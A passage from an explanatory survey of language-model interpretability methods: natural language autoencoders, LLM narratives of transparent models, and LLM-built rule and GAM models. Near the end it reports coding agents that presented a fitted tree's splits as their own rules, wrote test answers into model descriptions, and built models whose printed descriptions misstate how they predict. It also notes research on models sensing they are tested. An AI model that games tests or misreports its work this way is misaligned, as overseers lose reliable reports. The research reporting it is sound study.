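Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. A language model given only the explanations picked the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time, yet the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in those explanations. In one example, the source text gives Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the man's real name. The explanation gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but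 a reader can still tell that the text is about to finish giving someone's real name, and that may be most of what the reconstructor needs.

Flow-NLA is meant to fix a problem with the original method, which can give the verbaliser no reward for a true statement. In that method, the reconstructor makes a single best guess at the activation, and some true statements don't improve the guess. Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability, and the explanation correctly describes it as horizontal. That rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the best guess doesn't change. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it came from "right". The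 verbaliser's reward depends on how much its explanation helps across many levels of noise.

The table gives the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Original method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3 | 72.8 |

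Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful for prediction as those from the retrained originals. But most of their claims lacked support, and the new reward still does not check whether a claim is true. Some unsupported claims may be reasonable guesses about what comes next in the text, so the share of unsupported claims does not directly measure how often the explanations misdescribe the model.

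A more direct approach is to reward true statements. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this near the end of training, using a language model to judge which claims the text supported, and accuracy improved substantially. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

Follow-up questions cause more problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained verbalisers to answer specific questions about an activation. Rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one of these models gave a made-up rationale about a brand name being easy to remember. The paper describes such errors as harder to spot than those in unprompted explanations, because the question suggests a plausible answer. This weakens one of the main attractions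 of explaining models in words, the ability to ask follow-up questions.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom also worked on the original NLA paper, designed tests that resemble a real audit. In one, the target model, Qwen3-8B, had to judge a blogger's age group, when a book was written or the native language of an essay's author. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The explanations brought out information that the model held but could not report when asked, as supporters of the method hope. But the advantage may not last, because a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

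Another test measured whether a judge could tell from the NLA explanation why the model had made a mistake. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When it answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the mark and ran the model again to learn whether the mark had caused the error. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 steps of training, and a better training recipe did not help. On some other tests, including one for signs of the model's reasoning on maths problems, scores fell with longer training even as the reconstructions kept improving.

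Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a simple classifier trained on the activations could detect whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing used different models and hints, so both findings could be right.

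Denamganaï also tested whether a reader of the explanations can tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. Each lineup contained one true account and several fluent alternatives with one or two details changed. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a reader achieved, from 0% if the explanation added nothing to 100% for a perfect ranking. With Qwen2.5-7B, readers scored 58% to 74% when they only had to match an account to the right conversation. When the task was to reject the altered accounts, a language model that read the explanations scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. It scored 92% to 100% when it read the transcripts.

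The paper also proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand an explanation correctly. Suppose a verbaliser always wrote "penalised" where it should write "rewarded", and vice versa, and the reconstructor always switched them back. The FVE would be the same, but the explanations would mislead every human reader. The proof shows only that this could happen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French barely affected the reconstruction, which suggests that their NLAs rely mostly on ordinary meanings. But Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in one of the two NLAs tested.

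Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a related argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a good score shows that an explanation identifies the state but not that it is right about the state's role. They imagine an explanation with two parts: a list of apologetic words that activate the state, and a claim that the state is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. A false claim about what the state does would score just as well if it led to an equally close reconstruction.

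Šekrst and Geld apply this to Anthropic's claim that NLAs reveal when a model suspects it is being tested. NLA explanations suggested this suspicion in 26% of problems on a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure also fell or stayed level when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but point out that a state that only registers artificial wording would produce the same results.

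Their argument is a sound criticism of the reconstruction score, but it does not show that NLA explanations are usually wrong about a model's reasons. In the rigged calculator case, one was apparently right. Anthropic treats explanations as hypotheses to confirm by other means, but there may be no other way to confirm a hidden motive or an unspoken suspicion. Šekrst and Geld propose labelling every untested claim about a state's role as a hypothesis. Where possible, researchers would edit the claim, as they did with the rabbit, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies.

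### Training a model to describe its own computations

A different approach is to run experiments first and then train a model to report their results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* for three kinds of question: what kind of text activates an internal feature, how the output changes when researchers replace part of the model's internal state, and how the answer changes when they delete part of the input. Because the correct answers came from experiments, training directly rewarded accurate explanations.

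The researchers also asked whether a model can describe itself better than other models can. For the first kind of question, they trained several models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of scores shows how closely the descriptions matched existing labels, from 0 to 100. The second shows how well the descriptions predicted where complete activations, a type not used in training, would respond to new text, measured as a correlation multiplied by 100.

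| Source of the descriptions | Match with labels | Prediction for complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. The table supports a weaker claim, since Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, did as well as the target itself. Performance seems to depend on how similar the two models' activations are, as the paper also suggests. Similarity mattered more than size, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the small ones on complete activations. In practice, a developer could therefore use a closely related model to describe the one in service.

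The results on deleted inputs bear more directly on self-explanation. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explaining model had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and if so, what the new answer would be. Without special training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, but the answer changed in about half. After training it was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model with the same training. The researchers did not report results for a close relative of Qwen on this task, so the gap may again reflect similarity between models.

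This supports explaining opaque models in words more strongly than a high reconstruction score does, because each answer is a prediction that an experiment can refute. But the training covers only questions that someone can test by experiment, and whether a model is hiding a motive is not one of them. Li and colleagues say that people must check such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. Answers to the hint questions are easy to check, since anyone with access to the model can delete the hint and run the model again.

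## Having a language model describe a transparent model

Anyone who has the loan GAM's table of contributions can use it to check a sentence about the model. This is the main argument for having a transparent model make the prediction and a language model report it. A mistake in the report doesn't change the prediction, because the language model plays no part in making it, and readers can correct the mistake from the table.

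### Why a formula may not be enough

Most borrowers could not use the table themselves, and the EU's highest court has ruled that people in their position are entitled to more than a formula.

The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet did not explain how it had reached the result. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to CDBF, a Swiss banking-law centre, a court in Vienna took this to include at least the customer's data, the formula and the values the firm had assigned.

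The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, sets out a different standard, under which the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The court rejects both "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step, in a passage of the judgment that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes.

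The ruling requires an account that is both faithful and understandable, but because it concerned a secret credit score, it does not settle what a bank with a GAM would have to provide. The GAM's equation and curves are faithful, though many applicants could not follow them. A fluent account of an opaque model is easy to follow but may not match what the model did. An accurate description of a transparent model could meet both requirements, and an employee or a template could produce it as well as a language model could.

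The court also suggests telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. With a GAM, this is simple arithmetic. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 30%, which is −0.85 in log-odds. The applicant's total is −0.3, so it has to fall by 0.55 for the loan to be approved. A debt ratio that contributes +0.35 instead of +0.9 would be enough, and the bank can read that ratio off the curve.

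### TalkToEBM

TalkToEBM is an open-source program that connects a language model to an explainable boosting machine (EBM). Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues introduced it in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), and Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested it further. It works as follows:

1. The program turns each of the EBM's curves into text. The curves consist of flat steps, so a list of intervals and heights describes them exactly. One entry for age might be "81.5 to 85.5: 0.29".
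2. The language model receives an introduction to the task and the data, followed by a single curve. It describes the general pattern, answers more specific questions and writes a short summary.
3. The program repeats this for every curve.
4. In a new conversation, the language model receives all the summaries, along with a score for how much each input matters overall. It uses these to answer questions about the whole model.

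The main example is an EBM trained on records from 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s to predict whether a patient with pneumonia will die. Written as text, the whole model took 43,592 tokens, more than GPT-4, the language model used in these tests, could process at once. The longest single curve took only 2,345 tokens. Newer language models can process the whole EBM at once, but working through one curve at a time still keeps each task small.

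GPT-4's overview of the model named age as the most influential input, with risk rising particularly after 73. In simpler tests on 31 curves from several datasets, it read 64 of 75 values correctly. On a harder question, it read the right value but misinterpreted it. When Lengerich and colleagues asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 found the correct entry, 0.29, converted it from log-odds to a probability and answered 57.2%. They call this correct, but 0.29 is only the contribution of age, so the answer leaves out the baseline and every other input. The same mistake with the loan table would turn the +1.2 for missed payments into a 77% chance of default, when the model's estimate is 43%.

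The researchers also told GPT-4 to point out anything abnormal. One abnormality was in the curve for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. High levels are usually a bad sign, but the curve shows the risk of death falling beyond a level of about 5 and again beyond 10.4. GPT-4 suggested that there might be too few such patients for the model to learn the right pattern, or that they might receive more aggressive care. A clinician rated this answer as accurate and potentially useful. If more aggressive care is the reason, a hospital that used the model to pick out low-risk patients could withhold the treatment that kept these patients alive.

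Other surprises were less helpful. GPT-4 listed an initial rise in risk as albumin, a protein in the blood, increases to about 2.1. Lengerich and colleagues found three features of the curve that this could refer to, one of which came from missing measurements stored as zero. GPT-4 also listed as surprising the fall in risk as blood pressure rises, although the danger of extremely low blood pressure in hospital patients is well known, according to a footnote in the same paper. The items on the list are therefore leads for a doctor to follow up. A later section covers a test of whether such surprises are real.

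Repairs appear in the paper's title but are its least developed part. Lengerich and colleagues mention correcting the data, the model or the underlying system, but do not work through an example. For albumin, an obvious repair would be to record missing measurements separately from zeros and refit the model.

A language model might also repeat what it learned about pneumonia in training without reading the curves. GPT-3.5, an older model, did this. When Bordt and colleagues asked it about a pneumonia model without giving it the model, it invented five surprises, including a lower death rate among current smokers. GPT-4 replied that it had no curves to interpret. Bordt and colleagues then took a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic and swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 reported that being male raised the chance of survival and called the result counterintuitive. It also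 followed the curves when they turned a model of iris flowers upside down. These are only two examples, and Bordt and colleagues call the evidence "far from conclusive".

### Checking a narrative against the model

Suppose a language model writes this about the loan applicant: "The chance of default is 43%. Missed payments raised it most. Three years in the current job came next and also raised it, followed by the high debt ratio." A checking program can extract three claims about each input: whether it raised or lowered the chance of default (its sign), how its effect ranks by size, and the applicant's value for it. The program then compares these claims with the transparent model and the application.

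| Input | Sign claimed | Contribution | Rank claimed | True rank | Value claimed | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | raised | +1.2 | 1 | 1 | none given | some |
| Time in the job | raised | −0.4 | 2 | 3 | three years | two years |
| Debt ratio | raised | +0.9 | 3 | 2 | high | high |

The narrative is wrong about the job in all three respects, and it also gives the debt ratio the wrong rank. The program then adds up the model's contributions:

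−2.0 + 0.9 + 1.2 − 0.4 = −0.3

This converts to 43%, so the stated estimate is right. The sum can also reveal omissions. If a narrative never mentioned the job, its terms would add up to −2.0 + 0.9 + 1.2 = +0.1, which converts to 52% instead of 43%, showing that something was missing.

The sign of a contribution depends on where the curve's zero is. EBMs normally centre each curve so that its average is zero, but the modeller can move a curve up or down and adjust the baseline to compensate. If the lowest point on the job curve is −1.0, for applicants with very long service, the bank could raise the whole curve by 1.0 and lower the baseline to −3.0. The total would still be −3.0 + 0.9 + 1.2 + 0.6 = −0.3. But two years in the job would now contribute +0.6, so "the short time in the job raised the estimate" would pass the check, even though it is true only in comparison with applicants lower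 on the curve, such as the longest-serving, and false in comparison with the average. Lengerich and colleagues noticed that moving curves in this way changed GPT-4's descriptions and also affected people new to EBMs. A careful narrative therefore has to include the comparison, as in "lower than for the average applicant".

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) automates the checking and adds a correction step. One language model, the narrator, writes a paragraph about the four most important inputs. Another extracts the claimed ranks, signs and values, and a simple rule compares them with the correct ones. The narrator then revises its text. The researchers tested this on 100 predictions about exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes, starting from a deliberately weak set of narratives.

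With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of narratives flagged as unfaithful fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. When the researchers added another agent to make the text flow better, 25 or 28 narratives were still unfaithful at the end, depending on the version. That agent's suggestions made the writing more plausible but less faithful. It suggested grouping similar inputs together, which put them in the wrong order, and sometimes reversing an effect to match common sense.

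These counts come from the same checker that guided the revisions. He and Martens reviewed the narratives it flagged and found that some were arguably correct, because words like "slightly" and "marginally" do not clearly rank one input above another. They did not look for errors it had missed, because earlier work with a similar checker had found none.

The predictions came from random forests, opaque models made of many decision trees, and the correct answers came from SHAP. A narrative with a perfect score therefore matches the SHAP table, but the table may describe the forest inaccurately. With the loan GAM, the same procedure would compare the text with the model's own terms.

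### An audit that includes the decision

A narrative can describe every contribution correctly and still end with bad advice. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, therefore extend the audit to decisions. Their system estimates how much an advanced maths course would raise an American student's chance of enrolling at a four-year college. An opaque model makes the original estimates, and a separate method divides each one into contributions. For one student, the breakdown is:

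| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average effect | +0.2289 |
| Private school | −0.0463 |
| High maths achievement | −0.0409 |
| Low family socioeconomic status | +0.0382 |
| Expects to complete a bachelor's degree | +0.0306 |
| Maths achievement combined with school climate | −0.0156 |
| Residual | +0.0201 |
| Estimated effect | +0.2150 |

The residual is the part of the estimate that the listed terms do not explain. Including it makes this gap visible, whereas SHAP's contributions always add up exactly, so SHAP spreads any such gap among the inputs. A GAM has no residual if the narrative covers every term. Across all students in this study, the terms that Pan and colleagues kept explained about three quarters of the variation in the estimates.

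The researchers then trained a small language model to produce the estimate, the breakdown, the explanation and a recommendation by itself, on an ordinary laptop. The audit has four layers:

1. The breakdown must add up, the text must give every cited input's value and signed contribution, and every number in the text must come from the breakdown.
2. The cited inputs must be the ones that matter most.
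3. The recommendation must match the one implied by the original model, or by the true effect where researchers know it.
4. The system must not recommend the course to students it would harm.

For 1,834 students whose data the system had not used in training, 98.8% of the explanations passed the checks on their text. But the small model recommended the course to every student, including all 34 for whom the original model estimated no benefit. Its recommendations agreed with the original model's 98.1% of the time, the same score as a rule that always recommends the course.

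The 98.8% mainly measures whether the text is consistent with the breakdown, and the small model writes both. The small model's agreement with the original model was weaker. The two models had the same most important input for 81% of students, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.71.

Pan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. When the course would harm very few students, a realistic version of the original model recommended it to 93% of them, and the small model recommended it to all of them. The explanations were no less fluent or numerically consistent than before. Most of the errors came from the original model, so auditing the text alone would not have found them.

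### When the language model takes over the prediction

In TalkToEBM, the transparent model still makes the predictions. In Pan and colleagues' system, the language model makes them, which removes the main advantage of the arrangement. The same problem affects a method that starts from a transparent model. Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSS*, train a language model to reason along the path that a decision tree takes:

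1. They fit a decision tree to the data.
2. For each training case that the tree gets right, they record its path, such as "age above 26.5, body mass index above 9.625".
3. GPT-4.1 receives the case, the correct answer and the path, and writes an explanation in words that follows the path.
4. They create extra cases by changing some of the inputs without leaving the path.
5. They train a small language model on all these explanations, so that it can reason about new cases and predict the answer without the tree.

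Across five medical and financial datasets, the trained model never mentioned a nonexistent input or gave a wrong value for a real one. Fewer than 2% of its reasoning steps contained a false comparison, such as calling a number larger than a threshold when it was smaller. Hiding the inputs it had cited reduced its accuracy sharply, while hiding the others made little difference. This is good evidence that the cited inputs affected its answers.

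The language model was also more accurate than the tree on all five datasets. The largest gain was on diabetes, where it was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the tree, though each test set there had only 77 patients. To find out why, Yi and colleagues replaced the names of the inputs with labels such as "Feature A" and had GPT-4.1 follow the path without adding any medical or financial knowledge. Accuracy fell to about the tree's level, so the improvement came from what GPT-4.1 knew about the subject.

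That knowledge is useful, but nobody can check it against the tree. Whenever the language model is right and the tree is wrong, the language model's reasoning must differ from the tree's. ReSS is therefore better understood as a way to train an opaque model to give well-grounded reasons. A hospital that wanted explanations it could check completely would keep the tree as the predictor and use the language model only to describe each path in words, but it would lose the extra accuracy.

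### Turning examples into rules

Signs, ranks and values suit tabular data. A heartbeat recording, however, is a long series of measurements, and the evidence is in the shape of the curve. Some transparent models classify such data by comparing each new case with typical examples, called prototypes. A person can look at the prototypes but may not notice which part of the curve matters.

In *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations* (2026), Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 plots of three prototypes for each class and asked for short rules that distinguish the classes. For the Chinatown dataset, the rules were that one class starts clearly above zero and then drops, while the other stays near zero at the beginning. These explanations are post-hoc because the classifier was opaque and the researchers picked the prototypes after training. The language model's task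 would be the same for a transparent model that used the prototypes to make its predictions.

In a small study, 20 technically trained participants tried to predict the classifier's answers. They were right 78% of the time with the prototypes alone and 86% of the time with the rules as well. Nearly all the gain was on the Chinatown dataset. On a set of heartbeat recordings, accuracy rose only from 77% to 79%, but participants' average confidence rose from 2.7 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

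The wording of the rules helps explain the difference. The Chinatown rules include approximate thresholds, such as an early average of about 0.1, which a program could compare with the data. The heartbeat rules refer to several parts of the curve and use phrases such as "often" and "tends to". Participants found these hard to apply to borderline cases, and they would be just as hard to check with a program. GPT-5.1 also produced noticeably different heartbeat rules each time it ran.

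### Errors that survive the checks

A language model's prior assumptions can distort its description of a transparent model. One of He and Martens's tables showed that a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing an exam. The language model wrote that it lowered the chance, which sounds more reasonable. The sign check catches this kind of error, which matters because counterintuitive effects are often the ones people most need to know about.

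Reasons added by the language model are harder to deal with. "Missed payments raised the estimate because they suggest that the applicant is careless" has the correct sign, but nothing in the loan GAM supports the claim about carelessness. Pan and colleagues limit the problem by giving the language model that writes their training examples a short list of approved phrases, each based on a pattern in the fitted model, such as "lower mathematics achievement is associated with larger benefits". This keeps out invented causes, but it also excludes any explanation of why a pattern exists, which is what Clancey's students wanted from MYCIN. An alternative is to allow background knowledge but label it, so that "the model lowers the risk at high creatinine levels" is marked as a report and "these patients may receive more aggressive care" as a hypothesis.

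A selection of true sentences can also mislead. "Two years in the job lowered the estimate" is correct but on its own would give the applicant a far too favourable impression. Pan and colleagues cite terms from largest to smallest until those cited cover 90% of the total size of the contributions, with a maximum of five terms. For the loan applicant, missed payments and the debt ratio make up 84% of the total (2.1 out of 2.5), so the rule would also require citing the time in the job. For the 300-term GAM described earlier, the list would reach the five-term maximum at only 40%.

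Finally, Rudin complains that a separate explanation gives developers a second thing to troubleshoot. A transparent model makes this easier, since any disagreement with the table must come from the narrator or the checker, but finding out which can still take some work. In one of He and Martens's cases, a narrative listed the inputs in the right order but introduced the least important of the four with the words "most critically". The checker correctly reported a ranking error. Another agent, which turned such reports into instructions, then instructed the narrator to reorder the sentences and change nothing else. Because the order was already right, the narrator made no changes and the error remained. For a model as small as the loan GAM, a bank could avoid these problems by using a fixed template, if it is willing to give up follow-up questions.

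## Having a language model build a transparent model

A language model can also be used only during training, to help choose a transparent model's inputs, weights or rules. The transparent model then predicts alone, so there are no generated explanations to check. But someone still has to check that the finished model is as readable as it looks.

### A fixed weight for every phrase

Text has long been hard for transparent models. The simplest ones give each word a weight and add the weights, so they treat "not good" as "not" plus "good". Giving whole phrases their own weights helps only with phrases that recur, and most do not. In one collection of financial news sentences, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data appeared only once. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with two methods, Aug-GAM and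 Aug-Tree, which use a language model during training and discard it afterwards.

Aug-GAM relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The method feeds each phrase to the language model separately, adds up the embeddings of all the phrases in a text, and fits a single list of weights, w, to these sums:

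score = b + w · (φ1 + φ2 + ...) = b + w · φ1 + w · φ2 + ...

Here b is a baseline and each φ is one phrase's embedding. The second form of the equation is a GAM in which each phrase has the fixed coefficient w · φ.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers (real ones have hundreds) and training on film reviews gave w = (2, −1) and b = 0.1. If the embedding of "not bad" is (0.6, 0.2), its coefficient is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.0. If the embedding of "dull" is (−0.5, 0.4), its coefficient is −1.4. A review containing only these two phrases scores 0.1 + 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.3, which gives a 43% chance of being positive. Even if the word "tedious" never appeared in training, an embedding of (−0.4, 0.4) would give it a sensible coefficient of −1.2. Once the coefficients are in a table, the program only needs to look them up and add them.

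Aug-GAM has to embed each phrase in isolation to give it a single coefficient. If the language model processed the whole review at once, its numbers for "dull" would change with the surrounding words. Because phrases are embedded separately, Aug-GAM misses interactions between distant words. It classified 92.8% of the financial sentences correctly, compared with 85.0% for a model that learned each phrase's weight separately and 98.0% for BERT, an early language model, trained directly on the task.

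Aug-GAM's table shows exactly what each phrase contributes, but not why, because the coefficients come from BERT's embeddings. Readers can still compare the coefficients with what the phrases usually mean. For film reviews, the coefficients correlated at 0.63 with people's ratings of the phrases, compared with 0.39 for a model without embeddings. The table can have tens of thousands of entries, too many for anyone to read in full, but each prediction uses only the phrases in one text.

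Aug-Tree improves decision trees whose splits test whether a text contains a certain phrase. At each split, an ordinary algorithm picks the most useful phrase, such as "good". GPT-3 then suggests 100 similar phrases, and the program drops any that make the split worse at separating the classes. The finished split might check whether the text contains "good", "solid", "worthy" or "pleasing". Three doctoral students rated how well such additions matched the original phrase, and the averages for four datasets were between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for random pairings. The trees were less accurate than Aug-GAM, but a reader can check a split without doing any arithmetic.

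### Rules written one at a time

Newer language models can write the transparent model themselves. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, published in October, describe a program called CLIPPER that builds a set of rules. It takes its procedure from SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999, but a language model writes each rule in place of SLIPPER's automatic search:

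1. The program gives every training case the same weight and starts with a default rule that predicts the commoner class.
2. It draws up to 100 cases, favouring those with high weights, and shows them to the language model, which writes one rule as a short Python function.
3. It runs the rule on all the training cases and adds up the weights of the cases the rule covers. The total is p for cases of the rarer class, which the rule is meant to find, and q for the others.
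4. If the rule separates the classes well enough, the program keeps it with the weight α = ½ log((p + ε)/(q + ε)), where ε is a small constant. Otherwise it discards the rule and adjusts the default.
5. It lowers the weights of the cases that the rule got right, raises the weights of those it got wrong, and returns to step 2.

To classify a new case, the program starts with the default and adds the weights of all the rules that cover the case. The sign of the total gives the answer. The program does not use the language model at this stage.

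In one run, the task was to find people who earned more than $50,000 a year. The first rule covered people who were married, aged 30 or over, had at least a bachelor's degree and worked 40 hours a week or more. Its p was 0.141 and its q was 0.016, which gives it a weight of about 1.04. The language model had first tried the rule without the age limit, and adding the limit cut q by a quarter and left p unchanged. In the next round, high earners the rule had covered counted about a third as much as before, and people it had wrongly covered counted nearly three times as much.

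Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with other rule learners on seven tabular datasets. When CLIPPER and SLIPPER each used 100 of 1,200 cases per round, their average errors were 22.5% and 23.4%. SLIPPER normally searches all the data, which lowers its error to 22.0%. CLIPPER reached 21.7% when the language model also received the best single condition that SLIPPER's search had found for each input. With 2,000 cases, SLIPPER was slightly ahead, at 21.3% against 21.6%, so the language model helps most when data is scarce.

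Part of the method's advantage comes from using the meaning of the inputs. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names with meaningless codes, the average error across eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. But on a dataset about which students go to college, the error fell from 19.0% to 16.8%, so background knowledge can also make predictions worse.

The differences were larger on text. The table shows the percentage of errors with about 750 training examples.

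| Method | Five older public datasets | Economics abstracts labelled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER, reading the text | 14.8 | 6.9 |
| CLIPPER, using only which words occur | 16.4 | 9.0 |
| SLIPPER, using only which words occur | 26.0 | 8.4 |
| Best conventional tree learner on the older datasets | 21.3 | 13.4 |

The language model may have seen the older datasets during training. The labels for the economics abstracts came out after its training ended, and on these abstracts CLIPPER did slightly worse than SLIPPER when both could use only the presence of words. The abstracts may suit SLIPPER better, since CLIPPER led on them with only 50 training examples (13.6% against 17.7%). Even so, the gap of almost ten points on the older datasets probably overstates CLIPPER's advantage on new text.

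The rule sets are usually short, with a median of between 4.5 and 13.5 rules depending on the settings, although one fit produced 74. Readers can also see and delete conditions they might object to, such as the one about marriage in the rule above.

A reader cannot tell from the rules how the language model found them. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues gave the whole task to general coding agents and asked for a short sequence of if-then rules. OpenAI's Codex, running a model called Sol, installed a standard machine-learning library in 10 of its 24 runs. In one of these runs, on loan repayments, it fitted a decision tree and presented the tree's splits as rules it had written itself. The original instructions did not forbid this, but it defeated the purpose of the experiment. When the researchers banned this, Sol's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

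Sol's shortcut was an improvement for someone who only wants a good transparent model. The copied rules describe their own predictions as completely as any other rules do, and the runs without the ban were more accurate on average. The origin of the rules matters more to someone who reads them as a language model's knowledge about the subject, because rules copied from a fitted tree are only patterns in 250 training cases.

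### Searching for models that a language model can read

CLIPPER produces a rule set, a type of model that people already knew how to read. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (May 2026), Singh, Tan and colleagues had coding agents invent new types of model and had a language model judge how readable they were. They reason that AI agents now do much of the work of analysing data, while existing tools produce charts and tables designed for people.

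Each candidate is a program that can fit itself to a table, predict a number for each row and print a description of itself. The agent, either Claude Code or Codex, works in a loop:

1. It edits the program to try a new idea.
2. It fits the model to 65 datasets and compares the errors with those of other models.
3. It runs a set of tests in which GPT-4o sees only the printed description and answers questions about the model.
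4. It records both results and starts again, typically for 50 to 200 rounds.

The tests measure simulatability, with a language model in place of a person. In one example, the researchers generate data from the formula 3x0 + 2x1 plus noise and fit a linear model to it, which prints

y = 2.98 × x0 + 1.97 × x1 + 0.03 × x2 + 0.01.

GPT-4o must then give the model's prediction when x0 is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The correct answer is 5.97, and a program marks GPT-4o's answer right or wrong. The 200 tests also include questions about which input matters most, how a prediction changes with an input, and what input would produce a given prediction. GPT-4o failed a question of this last kind about the linear model, even though the equation contains everything needed to answer it.

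The agents worked with only 43 of the tests, and the researchers kept the other 157 for the final evaluation. The researchers told the agents not to write the answers into the models, but some of the models' printed descriptions included answers anyway. These models scored well on the 43 tests and much worse on the other 157.

Across nine runs, the agents produced 467 working models, which Singh and colleagues ranked with 16 existing ones by how well they predicted. A model that predicted best on every dataset would have a rank of 0, and one that predicted worst on every dataset would have a rank of 1. The readability score is the share of the 157 held-out tests that GPT-4o passed. TabPFN, an opaque neural network for tables, had a rank of 0.16 and a readability score of 0.17. Ordinary linear regression was the most readable existing model, with a score of 0.69, but predicted much less well.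 One of the new models, HingeEBM, seemed to combine the strengths of both, with a rank of 0.19 and a score of 0.71.

The researchers then packaged ten of the new models and gave them to four AI data-analysis agents. They tested the agents on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. GPT-4o graded the agents' work out of 10 by comparing it with the experts'. The weakest agent's average rose from 4.4 to 7.5, a gain of about 73%, and the strongest's from 8.1 to 8.7, a gain of 8%. Recommending an established package of transparent models in the same words changed the scores by no more than about 3%, so the prompt's wording alone doesn't explain the improvement.

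### What the printed description leaves out

HingeEBM's rank and its score measure different things. The model first fits an equation in which each input's effect can bend at certain points. If enough of the error remains, it fits an EBM to that error and adds the result to its predictions. The printed description omits the EBM and replaces each bending effect with a straight line. Its heading also gives the wrong type of model, "Ridge Regression", which is a standard linear method.

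An example in the paper's appendix shows how far apart the two can be. The researchers generated data in which the input x2 has a slope of 1.5 above zero and only 0.3 below it. HingeEBM printed

y = 1.9688 × x0 + 0.5194 × x1 + 1.5351 × x2 − 0.1190.

When x2 is −2 and the other inputs are 0, the printed equation gives about −3.2, but the correct value is −0.6. Singh and colleagues report that the hidden EBM captures the bend, so the model's prediction should be much closer to −0.6, and a reader who relied on the equation would be badly wrong about it.

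As with HingeEBM, the agents designed the display separately from the predictor in eight of the ten packaged models.

| Model | Rank (lower is better) | Score | What predicts besides the printed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 0.71 | an EBM that corrects the equation |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 0.68 | a random forest that corrects the curves |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 0.80 | boosted trees, for batches of cases |
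| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | nothing (it is a tree with four leaves) |

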